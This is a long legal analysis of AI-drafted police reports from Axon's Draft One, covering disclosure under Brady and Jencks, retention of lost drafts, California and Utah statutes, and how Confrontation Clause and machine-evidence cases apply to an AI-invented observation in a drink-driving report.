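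So the issue is whether the officer approved the AI draft before he changed it, not whether a tool wrote the words. With Draft One, he probably didn't approve it. Under the guide, he selects "Insert" if he thinks the draft is "a good starting point", and he types his name under the acknowledgement only after editing. A prosecutor could also cite *Palermo v. United States* (1959), where the Court thought it unfair to impeach a witness with "the product of the investigator's selections, interpretations and interpolations", a description that fits an AI draft rather well.

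An unadopted AI draft is therefore probably nobody's statement under these rules. If the officer signs the draft unchanged, he adopts all of it, but the defence already has that text in the final report. The defence lawyer would want the draft only to prove that the officer changed nothing.

The camera audio is much better Jencks material because it records the officer's own statements word for word, such as when he says at the window that he smells alcohol. His spoken notes to Draft One might also qualify, if the tool kept them.

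### What Draft One keeps

When EFF published its investigation in July 2025, Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version. If an officer used other records software, the draft disappeared once the officer pasted the text into that software and closed the browser window. EFF quoted an Axon product manager who said that the company had chosen this deliberately, to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors.

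Another Axon representative argued that an officer with a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. That is often true, but in *United States v. Ammar* (1983), the Third Circuit required the federal government to keep its agents' rough notes and draft reports so that a judge could decide whether the defence should have them. The comparison is also weak because a lawyer can at least ask an officer who typed his own draft why he wrote a sentence.

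EFF found that even listing the AI-assisted reports could be difficult. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not do it. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which required a disclosure in each report, searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. In Frederick, an Axon representative first told the police that there was no filter for such reports, but then exported the data because the company tracked those reports internally. If a local department says it cannot identify AI-assisted reports, a lawyer can ask whether the department has checked with Axon.

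The guide now describes two newer features, a department-wide report on Draft One use and an option to keep original drafts. Axon scheduled the option for December 2025 in response to new legislation, and leaves it off by default so that departments can update their policies and retention schedules first.

Even when a department turns on draft retention, Draft One saves only the unedited original, not the officer's successive edits. Comparing the original with the final report shows what changed overall, but not when, or whether a supervisor made the change. The saved text also doesn't include the absurd sentences that some departments have the software insert, because the software adds those later. The department can choose to delete each draft when it deletes the associated recordings. The department's audit trail in Axon Evidence, Axon's evidence-storage system, records changes to these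 settings, so a lawyer can find out when retention was turned on or off.

Axon may itself hold summaries of officers' edits. Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated a few weeks before EFF's investigation appeared, describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises the changes the officer made. Axon removes personal details and may keep the summaries for up to seven years. Departments can withdraw from the programme. A summary without names may be impossible to match to one arrest, so it would be a poor substitute for the draft, but it could still help a lawyer show what kinds of errors officers usually correct.

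### When the AI draft no longer exists

*Brady* requires prosecutors to disclose evidence, but a different line of cases governs evidence that the police failed to keep. The first, *California v. Trombetta* (1984), was also about drink-driving. Police had tested drivers' breath on a machine and had not preserved the samples, though this was technically possible. The Supreme Court found no violation, holding that the duty to preserve covers evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before it was lost and the defendant cannot reasonably get comparable evidence elsewhere. The drivers could still challenge the machine's calibration and question the officer who had used it.

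In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing from a boy who had been sexually assaulted, which ruined the chance of tests that might have helped the defence. The Court held that losing potentially useful evidence does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. Bad faith depends on what the police knew about the evidence's value to the defence when it was lost. Larry Youngblood went to prison, and newer DNA tests on the same evidence cleared him in 2000.

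A pending defence request for evidence doesn't remove the bad-faith requirement. In *Illinois v. Fisher* (2004), the Court applied *Youngblood* even though police had destroyed suspected cocaine while the defence's request for it was outstanding. The police had followed their normal procedures, and the defendant had been a fugitive for more than ten years.

Courts have treated officers' notes similarly. In *Killian v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed agents to destroy notes in good faith, as part of their normal practice, after copying the information into another document. Some appeals courts have been stricter. In *United States v. Harris* (1976), the Ninth Circuit told the FBI to keep its original interview notes because an agent should not decide alone what the defence may see. But courts that find a breach of such a rule often uphold the conviction if the agent acted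 in good faith and the loss did little harm.

Under these cases, the driver will probably lose. The officer who closed his browser window didn't know that the draft contained an invented sentence, so he could not have been hiding it. The draft was only potentially useful, and the prosecutor will say that the footage is comparable evidence. That is true on the question of whether the driver swayed, but the footage can't show whether the officer or the AI wrote that he did.

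Axon's remark about disclosure headaches gives the defence a better argument than most defendants have, because the company said publicly that avoiding disclosure was a reason for the design. An officer who throws away notes seldom admits to that motive. But the *Youngblood* test depends on what the police knew, and Axon's motive concerned drafts in general. The lawyer would need evidence that the department shared the motive, such as an email showing that it left retention off so that defence lawyers would have nothing to request. Since December 2025, a department can no longer say that the product gave it no choice.

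*Killian* also helps the prosecution less than it appears to. The notes in that case had served their purpose once the agents had copied out the information. But an AI draft shows which words came from the tool, and the final report cannot preserve that information.

State law may offer more. Tennessee's supreme court rejected the bad-faith test in *State v. Ferguson* (1999), a drink-driving case in which the police had taped over a video of the defendant's sobriety tests. Judges there weigh how negligent the police were, how important the evidence was and how strong the rest of the case is. In Arizona, a judge can tell jurors, without finding bad faith, that they may hold the loss of evidence against the state. The driver may be more likely to get such an instruction than a dismissal. In Palm Beach County, defence lawyers are already using the missing records to attack officers' credibility,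 according to Criminal Legal News' *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public*.

### California's statute

Since 1 January 2026, California Penal Code section 13663 (SB 524) has required departments to keep the AI draft.

Subdivision (a) requires each state or local law enforcement agency to maintain a policy on disclosure and signature. The final report must name every AI program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." KVPR (2025), a public radio station in Fresno, where police use Draft One, reported that this must appear at the bottom of each page, but the statute also allows it in the body of the text. The officer must sign to verify that he reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. Draft One's default acknowledgement lacks the required sentence and refers only to the officer's recollection,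 so a California department has to write its own to comply.

Subdivision (b) requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. A first draft is the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Keeping only that draft could mislead a court if the officer generated more than one. Suppose the first draft contained nothing about swaying, and the tool added a sentence about it when the officer asked for a longer version. Anyone comparing the first draft with the final report would conclude that the officer had written that sentence. An earlier version of the bill would have prevented this by requiring agencies to keep all drafts readily accessible, according to the California Legislature's summary of it.

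The same subdivision provides that a draft, unlike the final report, "shall not constitute an officer's statement". This is fair to officers, since it stops a lawyer from treating a machine's error as the officer's first account and his correction as a change of story. But California's discovery statute requires prosecutors to disclose their witnesses' statements, and a prosecutor could now argue that the AI draft isn't one. The defence would answer that the statute separately covers exculpatory evidence, and that no state law can narrow *Brady*. It could add that the legislature must have wanted someone to read the drafts. EFF, which supported the bill, understood it as meant to let judges and defence lawyers see who wrote what, but the section gives nobody a right to a copy of the draft.

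Subdivision (c) requires an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it used. The trail doesn't have to include the officer's notes to the tool, the settings, the model version or the individual edits.

Subdivision (d) restricts what vendors may do with police data. Vendors may disclose it under a court order, so a lawyer who wants material from Axon should get an order and not rely on a subpoena alone. They may also use the data to improve accuracy, which seems to allow Axon's analysis of edits.

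The definitions in subdivision (e) cover only systems that draft from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report. They leave out an officer who types a few notes into ChatGPT. Draft One can also work from typed details without any recording. A court might read the definitions broadly enough to cover these uses, but a lawyer shouldn't assume that an officer used no AI because a report lacks the disclosure. The section also sets no penalty and doesn't tell judges to exclude a report that violates it.

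A breach of the law could still help a lawyer argue bad faith. If the driver was arrested in California in 2026 and the department had left draft retention off, it could hardly call losing the draft acceptable normal practice. But courts often treat a broken rule as negligence rather than bad faith, so the lawyer would want to show that the department knew about the law and ignored it.

There is little evidence yet of how well departments comply. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) summarised the new duties for staff on 15 December 2025, about two weeks before they began, and said that a field directive or an addition to the department's manual would follow. Axon's software also makes it easy to breach the duties by losing the AI draft. If a court partially seals a case and the department redacts the narrative, the records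 system keeps the report but deletes the whole AI draft unless someone has downloaded it.

### Utah's law and the 2026 proposals

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as SB 180, took effect in May 2025. It requires any report that contains AI-generated content to include a disclaimer and a certification that the author has read and reviewed the report for accuracy. It doesn't require anyone to keep the AI draft. A lawyer in Utah may therefore learn that an AI tool helped write a report but have no way to find out which parts.

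In other respects, Utah's law is broader than California's. It covers any generative AI, so an officer who types notes into ChatGPT must disclose that. It also applies to every "other law enforcement record", which could include a warrant affidavit, while California's section refers only to reports.

In December 2025, EFF expected many more states to regulate or ban AI-written reports in the coming year. The title of Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026) suggests that the rules had not caught up by June. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), introduced in January as SB 205, would make agencies publish which AI products they use and how they have set the safeguards, including minimum editing, planted errors and limits on types of crime. Lawyers there should check whether the current code includes it.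 If agencies published these settings, lawyers wouldn't need a discovery request to get them, but the bill as introduced didn't require agencies to keep drafts.

### Prosecutors' own rules

Prosecutors decide which reports to accept, so they can set conditions without waiting for a statute. King County prosecutors began refusing AI-assisted reports in September 2024. In a memo quoted by EFF, Chief Deputy Prosecutor Daniel Clark wrote that his office did not fear advances in technology but had "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now". He left open the possibility of accepting such reports later.

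The office has shown no public sign of changing its ban. In 2025 its spokesperson, Casey McNerthney, said "We need every report to be written by a human", as quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*. EFF's year-end review that December cited the ban and reported no change to it.

If officers obey a ban, there should be no AI draft to disclose. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) describes a complaint that a Seattle police sergeant had used ChatGPT and Grammarly to help write internal reports. The sergeant admitted using AI, and the department had no AI policy of its own at the time. If an officer used AI this way in a criminal case, *Kyles* would still make the prosecutor responsible for evidence in police hands that is favourable to the defence.

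Other offices prefer disclosure. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested disclosure before the state required it, but EFF found that police in Campbell started using Draft One before Axon had finished the disclosure feature. Maricopa County's proposed wording would also have officers declare that AI served only as a writing aid.

In Michigan, Wayne County Prosecutor Kym Worthy warned police chiefs in a letter that AI errors can jeopardise court cases, and said she was working on a policy, according to the Daily Press article *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Ron Wiles, who directs the state's association of police chiefs, also warned that officers must take the time to check each report. The assistant chief in Portage said Draft One had made reports more accurate because officers now describe aloud what they see.

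Worthy could accept AI-assisted reports only from departments that turn on draft retention and send the AI draft with the case file. Her prosecutors could then compare the draft with the submitted report before filing charges, and would have the draft ready when the defence asked for it.

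## Applying the cases on forensic reports

If the driver turns down a plea and goes to trial, the Confrontation Clause applies in full. The U.S. Supreme Court's most detailed rules about who must testify come from cases on laboratory reports. These reports resemble AI-assisted police reports in that an official signs them for use in a prosecution, although someone or something else did part of the work.

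The Court has had to decide when a *substitute witness* may testify to the findings of an absent person who did the work. A defence lawyer can argue that an officer who repeats an AI draft is a substitute witness too. At most trials, the police report is inadmissible hearsay, so the officer testifies instead. The argument therefore matters when the officer's testimony only repeats the report.

### From a taped interview to a blood test

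The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). Michael Crawford stabbed a man who had allegedly tried to rape Crawford's wife, Sylvia, and claimed self-defence. Washington's marital privilege kept her from testifying, so prosecutors played the jury a recording of her police interview, which cast doubt on whether the man had drawn a weapon before Crawford attacked him. The Washington courts allowed the recording because they considered her statement reliable.

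The Supreme Court reversed. Prosecutors can use an absent person's testimonial statement as proof only if that person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. The Court reasoned that the Clause requires reliability to be tested in a particular way, by cross-examination. Judges who had assessed reliability themselves had contradicted one another. One court trusted a statement because it was "detailed", while another trusted a different statement because the part accusing someone else was "fleeting".

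Questioning might have shown that the order of events in Sylvia's interview, on which the self-defence claim depended, came from a detective's question. The detective asked her whether the man did anything to fight back "from this assault". A drafting tool can introduce a fact in much the same way, and the final report will then attribute it to the officer.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to laboratory reports in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Prosecutors had proved that powder seized by Boston police was cocaine by using three sworn certificates from state analysts who did not testify. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the analysts were witnesses and had to appear. Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific testing was different. The majority answered that cross-examination could expose an analyst who was incompetent or guilty of "drylabbing", reporting the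 results of tests that nobody ran. The sentence about swaying is similar to drylabbing in that it reports an observation the officer does not remember making.

The majority in *Melendez-Diaz* accepted that there might be better ways to check a drug test than questioning the analyst, but held that the Constitution guarantees the chance to question the analyst. A prosecutor therefore can't defeat a valid confrontation objection by pointing out that the defence has the body-camera footage. It also didn't matter that the defendant could have subpoenaed the analysts himself, because the prosecution has to bring its own witnesses. But states may require the defence to demand before trial that an analyst appear, and a defendant whose lawyer misses the deadline can lose the right.

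In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), police obtained a warrant for Donald Bullcoming's blood after he rear-ended a pickup truck and refused a breath test. An analyst, Curtis Caylor, certified an alcohol level of 0.21, above the 0.16 threshold for aggravated drink-driving. By the trial, Caylor was on unpaid leave for an undisclosed reason, and the state instead called his colleague Gerasimos Razatos, who knew the equipment but had neither performed nor watched the test.

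New Mexico's supreme court had allowed this on the theory that the testing machine was the "true 'accuser'" (Indiana Courts, 2011) and Caylor a "mere scrivener". The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, again by five to four. Besides the test result, Caylor had certified that the seal was unbroken, that the sample matched the paperwork and that he had followed the protocol. Razatos could not say what Caylor had observed or expose any mistakes or lies in his certification. The defendant was entitled to question the analyst who made it.

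The Court in *Bullcoming* also gave the example of a radar gun reading recorded in one police officer's report. A second officer can't present that reading just because he understands radar guns and knows the department's procedures. By the same reasoning, the sergeant who approved the drink-driving report can't present it in place of the arresting officer, however well he knows Draft One.

### Experts who rely on someone else's work

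The justices then split in *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), as the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) recounts. A private laboratory had produced a DNA profile from a rape victim's swabs. A state analyst, Sandra Lambatos, testified that the profile matched Sandy Williams, although she had no first-hand knowledge of how the laboratory had produced it. Four justices thought she could mention the laboratory's findings to explain her own opinion, because findings used that way were not serving as proof. Five rejected that reasoning. But one of the five, Clarence Thomas, thought the laboratory's report was too informal to be testimonial, so Williams lost without a majority agreeing on who should have testified.

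*Smith* settled part of this. Arizona police had found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast tested the material but left the laboratory before the trial, so prosecutors called Greggory Longoni to testify in her place. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *Sixth Amendment — Confrontation Clause — Smith v. Arizona*, he admitted that, apart from the laboratory's general methods, he based his opinions only on her report and notes. When the prosecutor asked whether Rast had checked for contamination, Longoni said, "According to the notes, yes." He then gave what the state called his independent opinion of each item, which always matched hers.

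Seven justices held that when an expert repeats someone's statement to support an opinion, and the statement supports the opinion only if it is true, the prosecution is using the statement as proof. If the statement is also testimonial, the person who made it must normally appear. The Court left Arizona's courts to decide whether Rast's records were testimonial, noting that analysts write some records for quality control or as reminders to themselves. Longoni could still have described the laboratory's usual practices. He could also have said what would follow if certain test results were true, as long as the prosecution proved those results another way.

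Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that Longoni had gone too far, but called the majority's rule a "crippling wound on modern evidence law". Experts routinely rely on data that others collected, and Alito thought a judge could tell jurors to use such material only to weigh the expert's opinion.

### The officer as a substitute witness

Suppose the prosecutor asks about the driver's balance and the officer replies, "According to my report, he swayed." His answer is very close to Longoni's about contamination. The officer knows about the swaying only from a document, and the sentence helps the prosecution only if it is true. He can describe how Draft One usually works, as Longoni could describe the laboratory, but he can't explain why the model wrote this sentence.

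The resemblance is even closer if the officer gives an opinion. Prosecutors in drink-driving cases often ask officers whether the driver seemed impaired. If the officer says yes and cites the swaying as one reason, the prosecutor might argue that evidence of the swaying is offered only to explain his opinion. Seven justices rejected that argument in *Smith*.

Longoni, however, was speaking for Rast, a person who could have testified. The Clause gives a defendant the right to confront "witnesses", and in a separate line of cases courts have mostly refused to treat a machine as a declarant. If the officer is the only person who ever made a statement about swaying, he is not standing in for another witness as Longoni was.

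The sentence about the four beers has an absent declarant, the passenger. In *Crawford*, the Court discussed a similar problem in the trial of Sir Walter Raleigh, whom a jury convicted of treason in 1603 after hearing an absent accuser's statements. Raleigh was free to confront the people who read those statements aloud, but that did not help him. Cross-examining the officer about the beers would not help the driver either.

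Whether the passenger has to testify depends on whom she was talking to, because *Crawford* distinguishes a formal statement to officials from a casual remark to an acquaintance. Courts also treat statements that help police deal with an ongoing emergency differently, but the car had already stopped. A judge who has only the report might read the model's phrase "the passenger stated" as an answer to the police and exclude the remark, which would hurt the prosecution. A prosecutor who wants to use the remark should start with the recording, although the remark would still have to satisfy the hearsay rule.

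Suppose a second officer had been at the stop and had said near the camera, "He can't stand up straight." If the software mistook his voice for the arresting officer's, the draft might say, "I observed that the driver could not stand up straight." If the arresting officer signed that draft, he would be a much clearer example of a substitute witness. This is essentially the radar-gun example from *Bullcoming*, in which one officer presents what another observed, except that here the report doesn't show that there was another officer.

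The second officer's remark might not be testimonial if he was only warning his colleague that the driver could fall. But an officer who follows Axon's advice to say his observations aloud is speaking largely to get a fact into a police report, so his remark looks much more like testimony. Defence lawyers should listen to the recording for other officers' voices and check whether the report attributes their observations to the officer who signed it.

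### Whether the officer's presence is enough

The prosecutor has a good reply to the comparison with Longoni. Longoni had no connection with the case until he replaced Rast, but the officer stopped the car, stood near the driver and signed the report. The officer has also come to court. In a footnote to *Crawford*, the Court wrote that if a declarant appears for cross-examination, the Clause "places no constraints at all" on using his earlier testimonial statements. If the officer adopted all four sentences by signing the report, all four are his earlier statements.

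This reply clearly works for the smell of alcohol and the bloodshot eyes. The officer perceived both and can answer questions about them, even though software reworded what he said about the smell. The reply also works if he testifies that he remembers the driver swaying. Even if that memory came from reading the draft, he is giving live evidence, and the defence can confront him with the footage. The reply does not work for the passenger's remark if that was testimonial, because questioning the officer can't replace questioning her.

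The sentence about swaying is the hard case if the officer does not remember any swaying. Under the same footnote in *Crawford*, the Clause allows an earlier statement if the person who made it is in court "to defend or explain it", but this officer is present and can do neither. The prosecutor would cite *United States v. Owens* (1988), in which the Court found the Clause satisfied even though the witness's memory had failed. That witness, however, had experienced the event he was asked about.

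The Court's reasoning in *Bullcoming* was about what Caylor knew and had seen, but the wording of the holding gives the prosecutor another argument. The Court rejected testimony from a scientist who "did not sign the certification or perform or observe the test", and a prosecutor could read this to mean that anyone who signed is an acceptable witness. If a signature were enough, though, Arizona could have had Longoni sign Rast's report the day before the trial, and the majority in *Smith* was plainly unwilling to permit "easy evasion" of the Clause.

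An Ohio appeals court has since held that a defendant had a right to question the people who handled the evidence and ran the tests, even though the analysts who wrote the reports testified. In the case, *State v. Hale*, which Sharp describes in *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams*, two analysts had drawn the final conclusions from DNA tests and drafted the reports, but neither had done the laboratory work. The court found that they had relied on absent colleagues' statements, both by describing procedures and precautions they had not seen and by basing their conclusions on the colleagues' data.

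*Hale* is probably the defence's best precedent on the sentence about swaying, because the officer also produced a final document containing something he can't vouch for. But the missing contributors in *Hale* were people whom the court could require the prosecution to call. A court will probably find that the Clause is satisfied if the officer testifies, since the prosecution has no other witness to the swaying.

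Oddly, the driver has a weaker constitutional objection because software invented the swaying. His objection would be strong if a colleague of the officer had invented it and then failed to appear. His lawyer would do better to rely on Rule 602 and argue that the officer has no personal knowledge of the swaying. The reasoning in *Smith* still helps with that argument, because it shows that reading a record does not give someone knowledge that the events in it happened.

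### How many contributors must appear

*Smith* involved one absent analyst, but many laboratories divide the work. Sharp cites a brief in which prosecutors' groups wrote that between 14 and 30 people may work on a single case. Calling them all to testify would be expensive, and they could not test other samples while they waited at the courthouse. An AI-assisted police report also has many contributors, if one counts the officer, the people on the recording, the supervisor, the department's administrators and the staff of at least two software companies.

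In a footnote in *Melendez-Diaz*, the Supreme Court partly answered this question by explaining that not everyone who handled the evidence has to testify. Prosecutors choose which steps they need to prove, but any testimony they use must be live if the defendant objects. Asking whose statements the prosecution is relying on is therefore more useful than counting everyone who contributed.

Courts have disagreed about how to apply this to teams. The decisions below date from the first months after *Smith*, and Sharp discusses all of them.

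| Decision | What the witness had done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Peterson* (Michigan, July 2024) | Interpreted DNA data and wrote the report, but did not generate the defendant's profile | Returned to the trial court to establish what the "raw data" was and whether it was testimonial |
| *State v. Shea* (Minnesota, September 2024) | Reviewed another scientist's results and the machine-generated DNA profiles | No violation, because she was directly involved |
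| *State v. Hale* (Ohio, November 2024) | Drew the final conclusions and drafted the reports | Violation |
| *State v. McElveen* (Louisiana, December 2024) | Supervised the laboratory and reviewed the work after testing | Witness could say that the laboratory had followed its procedures |
| *Gourley v. State* (Texas, 2025) | Drew his own conclusions from data that another analyst had produced | No violation |

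*Shea* is the most helpful of these cases to a prosecutor with an AI-assisted report, because the officer also reviewed a machine's output before he signed. But Sharp doubts that the decision fits *Smith*. A reviewer who reads a colleague's results can't know whether the colleague followed the procedures. Similarly, an officer who reads a fluent draft can't tell from the text whether the model kept to the recording.

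*Gourley* and *Peterson* both depended on "raw data", and Sharp warns that lawyers could use this label to get around *Smith*. He imagines an expert who testifies to a car's speed using only a police officer's notes. If a court called the notes raw data, the expert could present the officer's estimate without the officer testifying. A prosecutor might also call Draft One's output raw data. That argument has some force for the machine transcript, but much less for the AI draft, because the model has by then selected and interpreted what was on the recording. An officer who listens to the audio himself and writes his own account is more like the analyst in *Gourley*.

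Laboratories can also solve the problem by testing the sample again. In *United States v. Moore* (2024), a federal court in Ohio allowed a new analyst to testify because she had retested the same sample and could speak from her own knowledge. For an AI-drafted police report, the equivalent is for the officer to watch the footage, because running the audio through Draft One again would only produce another draft. The officer could then testify about what the footage shows, though the jury can usually watch it too.

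Most of the other contributors to the police report would not have to testify. The supervisor who approved it would have to testify only if the prosecutor used the approval as evidence, for instance by telling jurors that a sergeant had confirmed the report was accurate. On the form in *Bullcoming*, a reviewer similarly certified that Caylor had followed the established procedure.

Axon's engineers wrote their standing instructions before the stop and said nothing about this driver. *Melendez-Diaz* suggests that routine equipment-maintenance records may not be testimonial, and a court would probably treat general documents about the software the same way. But if Axon gave prosecutors a certificate, prepared for trial, stating that the tool had worked properly on the night of the arrest, whoever signed it would be in much the same position as the analysts who certified the cocaine.

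The prosecution may therefore need to call only the arresting officer, the passenger if her remark was testimonial, and any other officer whose observations it uses. Even if it calls all of them, it might still have no witness who can explain the sentence about swaying.

### Whether the testimonial test will last

These rules apply only to testimonial statements, and some justices are dissatisfied with how the Court identifies those statements. Under its usual test, a court asks whether a statement's "primary purpose" was to establish facts for a prosecution. Alito and Justice Neil Gorsuch both wrote separately in *Franklin v. New York* (2025). According to Sharp, Alito pointed to newer scholarship that casts doubt on the history behind *Crawford*, and Gorsuch wrote that the Court had "never quite settled on what the primary purpose test is".

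A new test might make little difference to the final report. An arresting officer signs it knowing that prosecutors will use it, and the majority in *Melendez-Diaz* treated an officer's crime-scene report as an obvious example of evidence the defence may question. Thomas's test depends on how formal a statement is. A sworn affidavit would surely meet it, and perhaps a signed report with a formal acknowledgement would too, but an unsigned AI draft probably would not.

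The choice of test matters more for the AI draft itself. In his separate opinion in *Smith*, Gorsuch asked whether the purpose that counts is the speaker's, the government's in obtaining the statement, or the one an objective observer would see. A model has no purpose in the sense that a witness does, so a test based on the speaker's purpose gives no clear answer. The government's purpose is easier to identify, because the department obtained the draft to make a police report. Gorsuch also suggested that the Clause might cover anyone who furnishes evidence, or any statement that conveys a factual assertion. Under either reading, the Clause could cover the passenger's remark even if she was only talking to the driver.

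If the Court returned to the approach it abandoned in *Crawford*, a judge could admit an absent officer's report after finding it reliable. Detail invented by the AI could then help persuade the judge that the report is reliable, as it can at a probation hearing.

The separate opinions in *Franklin* did not change the law, so trial courts must still apply *Crawford* and *Smith*. The driver's lawyer should object to the passenger's remark and the sentence about swaying under both the Confrontation Clause and the rules of evidence, and ask the judge to rule on each sentence separately. Without an objection at trial, the driver could lose on appeal even if he is right about the law, as Manoucheka Charles did.

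## Applying the cases on machine-generated statements

The cases on forensic reports concern people who did not come to court. Because no person supplied the sentence about swaying, a prosecutor might instead cite cases in which courts have held that information a machine produces is not hearsay and that the Confrontation Clause does not cover it. Lawyers call such information a *machine-generated statement*, although the courts' main point is that it is not legally a statement.

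Part of the reason is that Rule 801 defines a statement as something only a person can make. The rest is practical, since a machine can't take an oath or answer questions and has no motive to lie. Courts therefore ask whether it was working properly.

### Blood, telephone calls and a map

In January 2004, a US Park Police officer stopped Dwonne Washington, who was driving at about 30 miles per hour in a 55 zone, and smelled the drug PCP. Three technicians at a military laboratory ran a sample of Washington's blood through a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a substance into its chemical components, and it printed about 20 pages of data and graphs. The laboratory's director, Barry Levine, had neither seen the blood nor run the tests, but he read the printout and testified that the blood contained PCP and alcohol. Washington argued that he had a right to question the technicians.

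Judge Niemeyer, writing for a divided Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Washington* (2007), rejected this argument. The technicians had never stated that the blood contained PCP. They could only have pointed to the printout, and Levine could read that himself. Niemeyer contrasted the chromatograph with a typewriter or telephone, which conveys what its operator wants to say. The chromatograph's data came from the blood, "independent of what the operator would say about the sample".

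Judge Michael dissented, pointing out that a technician has to calibrate the instrument, insert the blood without contaminating it, monitor the test, annotate the results and sign the report. In his view, a machine's output is nobody's statement only if the machine produced it without human assistance or input. The Supreme Court later accepted part of this reasoning in *Bullcoming*, where the analyst had certified more than the machine's number.

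The Eleventh Circuit agreed with Niemeyer in a case about telephone records. Turhan Jamar Lamons was a flight attendant who did not want to fly to Boston a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Prosecutors accused him of calling a gate at Atlanta airport and making a threat against his own flight. The airline's system showed that someone had answered a call at that gate at 8:17 a.m. Billing data from the telephone company Sprint showed ten calls from his mobile phone to the airline's toll-free number between 8:04 and 8:23, including one at 8:16 that lasted about half a minute. Before the trial, an employee of a software company used its program to turn the data into a readable table.

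Judge Tjoflat's opinion in *United States v. Lamons* (2008) held that neither Sprint's call data nor the table an employee made from it contained a human statement. Sprint's equipment had recorded the calls without human intervention, and the employee had only formatted the data. Tjoflat reasoned that confrontation guards against lying, and that *authentication* is better protection against a machine's mechanical errors. Authentication requires the party offering evidence to show that it is what that party claims it is.

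The result of a Ninth Circuit case depended on whether a person or a program had put a mark on a map. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. One agent testified that she had recorded the location on a handheld GPS device. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack north of the border, labelled with the coordinates she had recorded, but nobody testified about how the tack got there.

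In *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), Judge Kozinski treated the satellite image as a photograph, which makes no assertion. The labelled tack, however, asserted that those coordinates were at that spot. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it, like an X marked "hidden treasure" on a paper map, but not if the program had, because then no person had made the assertion. The judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth and got an identical tack, so they concluded that the program had placed it. The same test could not have shown who or what wrote the sentence about swaying, because a language model can produce different text each time.

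### Cameras and DNA software

Carmen Goldsmith received a $436 fine for driving through a red light in Inglewood, California. The only witness was a police investigator who had not seen her do it. He presented three photographs and a 12-second video from an automatic camera. According to data the camera system had printed on the first photograph, the light had been red for 0.27 seconds and she was travelling at 53 miles per hour.

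The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Goldsmith* (2014) held that neither the images nor the data were hearsay, because nobody was watching the junction and deciding when to take pictures. The investigator's account of how the system worked was enough to authenticate them, and the prosecution did not need testimony from a technician at Redflex, the company that maintained the system.

Two parts of the decision would help a defence lawyer faced with an AI draft. California presumes that a printout accurately represents the data in a computer, but the court explained that this means only that the printing worked. The presumption would help prove that a printed AI draft matches the stored one, but not that the driver swayed. The court also distinguished earlier cases about computer-enhanced photographs and computer animations, which involve more than automatic recording. An AI draft has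 more in common with those than with a traffic camera's pictures.

Chief Judge DiFiore's opinion in *People v Wakefield* (2022), from New York's highest court, concerned software with a much larger role in producing the evidence. Prosecutors accused John Wakefield of strangling a man with a guitar-amplifier cord. The state police laboratory calculated a 1 in 1,088 probability that an unrelated person had contributed to the DNA on the back of the victim's collar. Prosecutors then had the company Cybergenetics analyse the laboratory's data with its TrueAllele program, which also uses faint signals that the laboratory disregarded. TrueAllele calculated that Wakefield was 170 quintillion times more likely to be a contributor than an unrelated Black person.

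The defence wanted the program's *source code*, the instructions its programmers wrote. It argued that the code was the real witness and that Mark Perlin, who founded the company and developed the program, was only a surrogate. The court agreed that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, because Cybergenetics had prepared it for the prosecution. But it held that the code was not a declarant, since nobody can cross-examine it, and that Wakefield's opportunity to question both Perlin and the laboratory analyst was enough.

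*Wakefield* therefore differs from the other four decisions, in which the machine's output did not trigger the right of confrontation. It supports the argument that a report prepared for a prosecution can be testimonial even when software did most of the analysis. It is less clear who would take Perlin's place in the drink-driving case. An engineer from Axon could explain how the model works in general, but probably not why it added the swaying.

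### Whether the machine produced the content

These decisions mostly depend on whether the machine produced the content or only stored or reworked what people had said. Tjoflat described a spectrum from Sprint's billing data to his own judicial opinion, which was entirely a human statement even though he had used a word processor. He also distinguished the billing data from records that people type into a computer. He left open how to treat material in between, such as a scientific report in which a person interprets the results.

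An AI draft also belongs in the middle, because software has interpreted what people said. But the sentences about the smell of alcohol and the bloodshot eyes are at or near the word-processing end, because the officer supplied their content.

The passenger's remark is still her statement, so a prosecutor can't avoid the hearsay rule by pointing out that software wrote it down. But if the model added the word "beers", the sentence combines her statement with machine output. The cases are little help in separating the two, because a chromatograph or a traffic camera doesn't mix its readings with a bystander's words.

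The model produced the statement about swaying and nobody had said it, so on a literal reading of Rule 801 it is not hearsay. But the reasoning in *Washington* gives no ground for trusting it. Different blood would have produced a different printout, and different coordinates would have moved the tack. The sentence about swaying did not depend on anything the driver did, because the tool had only the audio and nobody mentioned his balance. The rule for machine output was developed for measurements, and a court that admitted this sentence under it would be applying it to a tool that had not measured anything.

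A prosecutor could correctly answer that the hearsay rule refers to a "person" and does not mention measurement. The defence should therefore not rely on a hearsay objection alone, but also argue that the sentence is not evidence of how the driver stood.

### Who answers for the swaying

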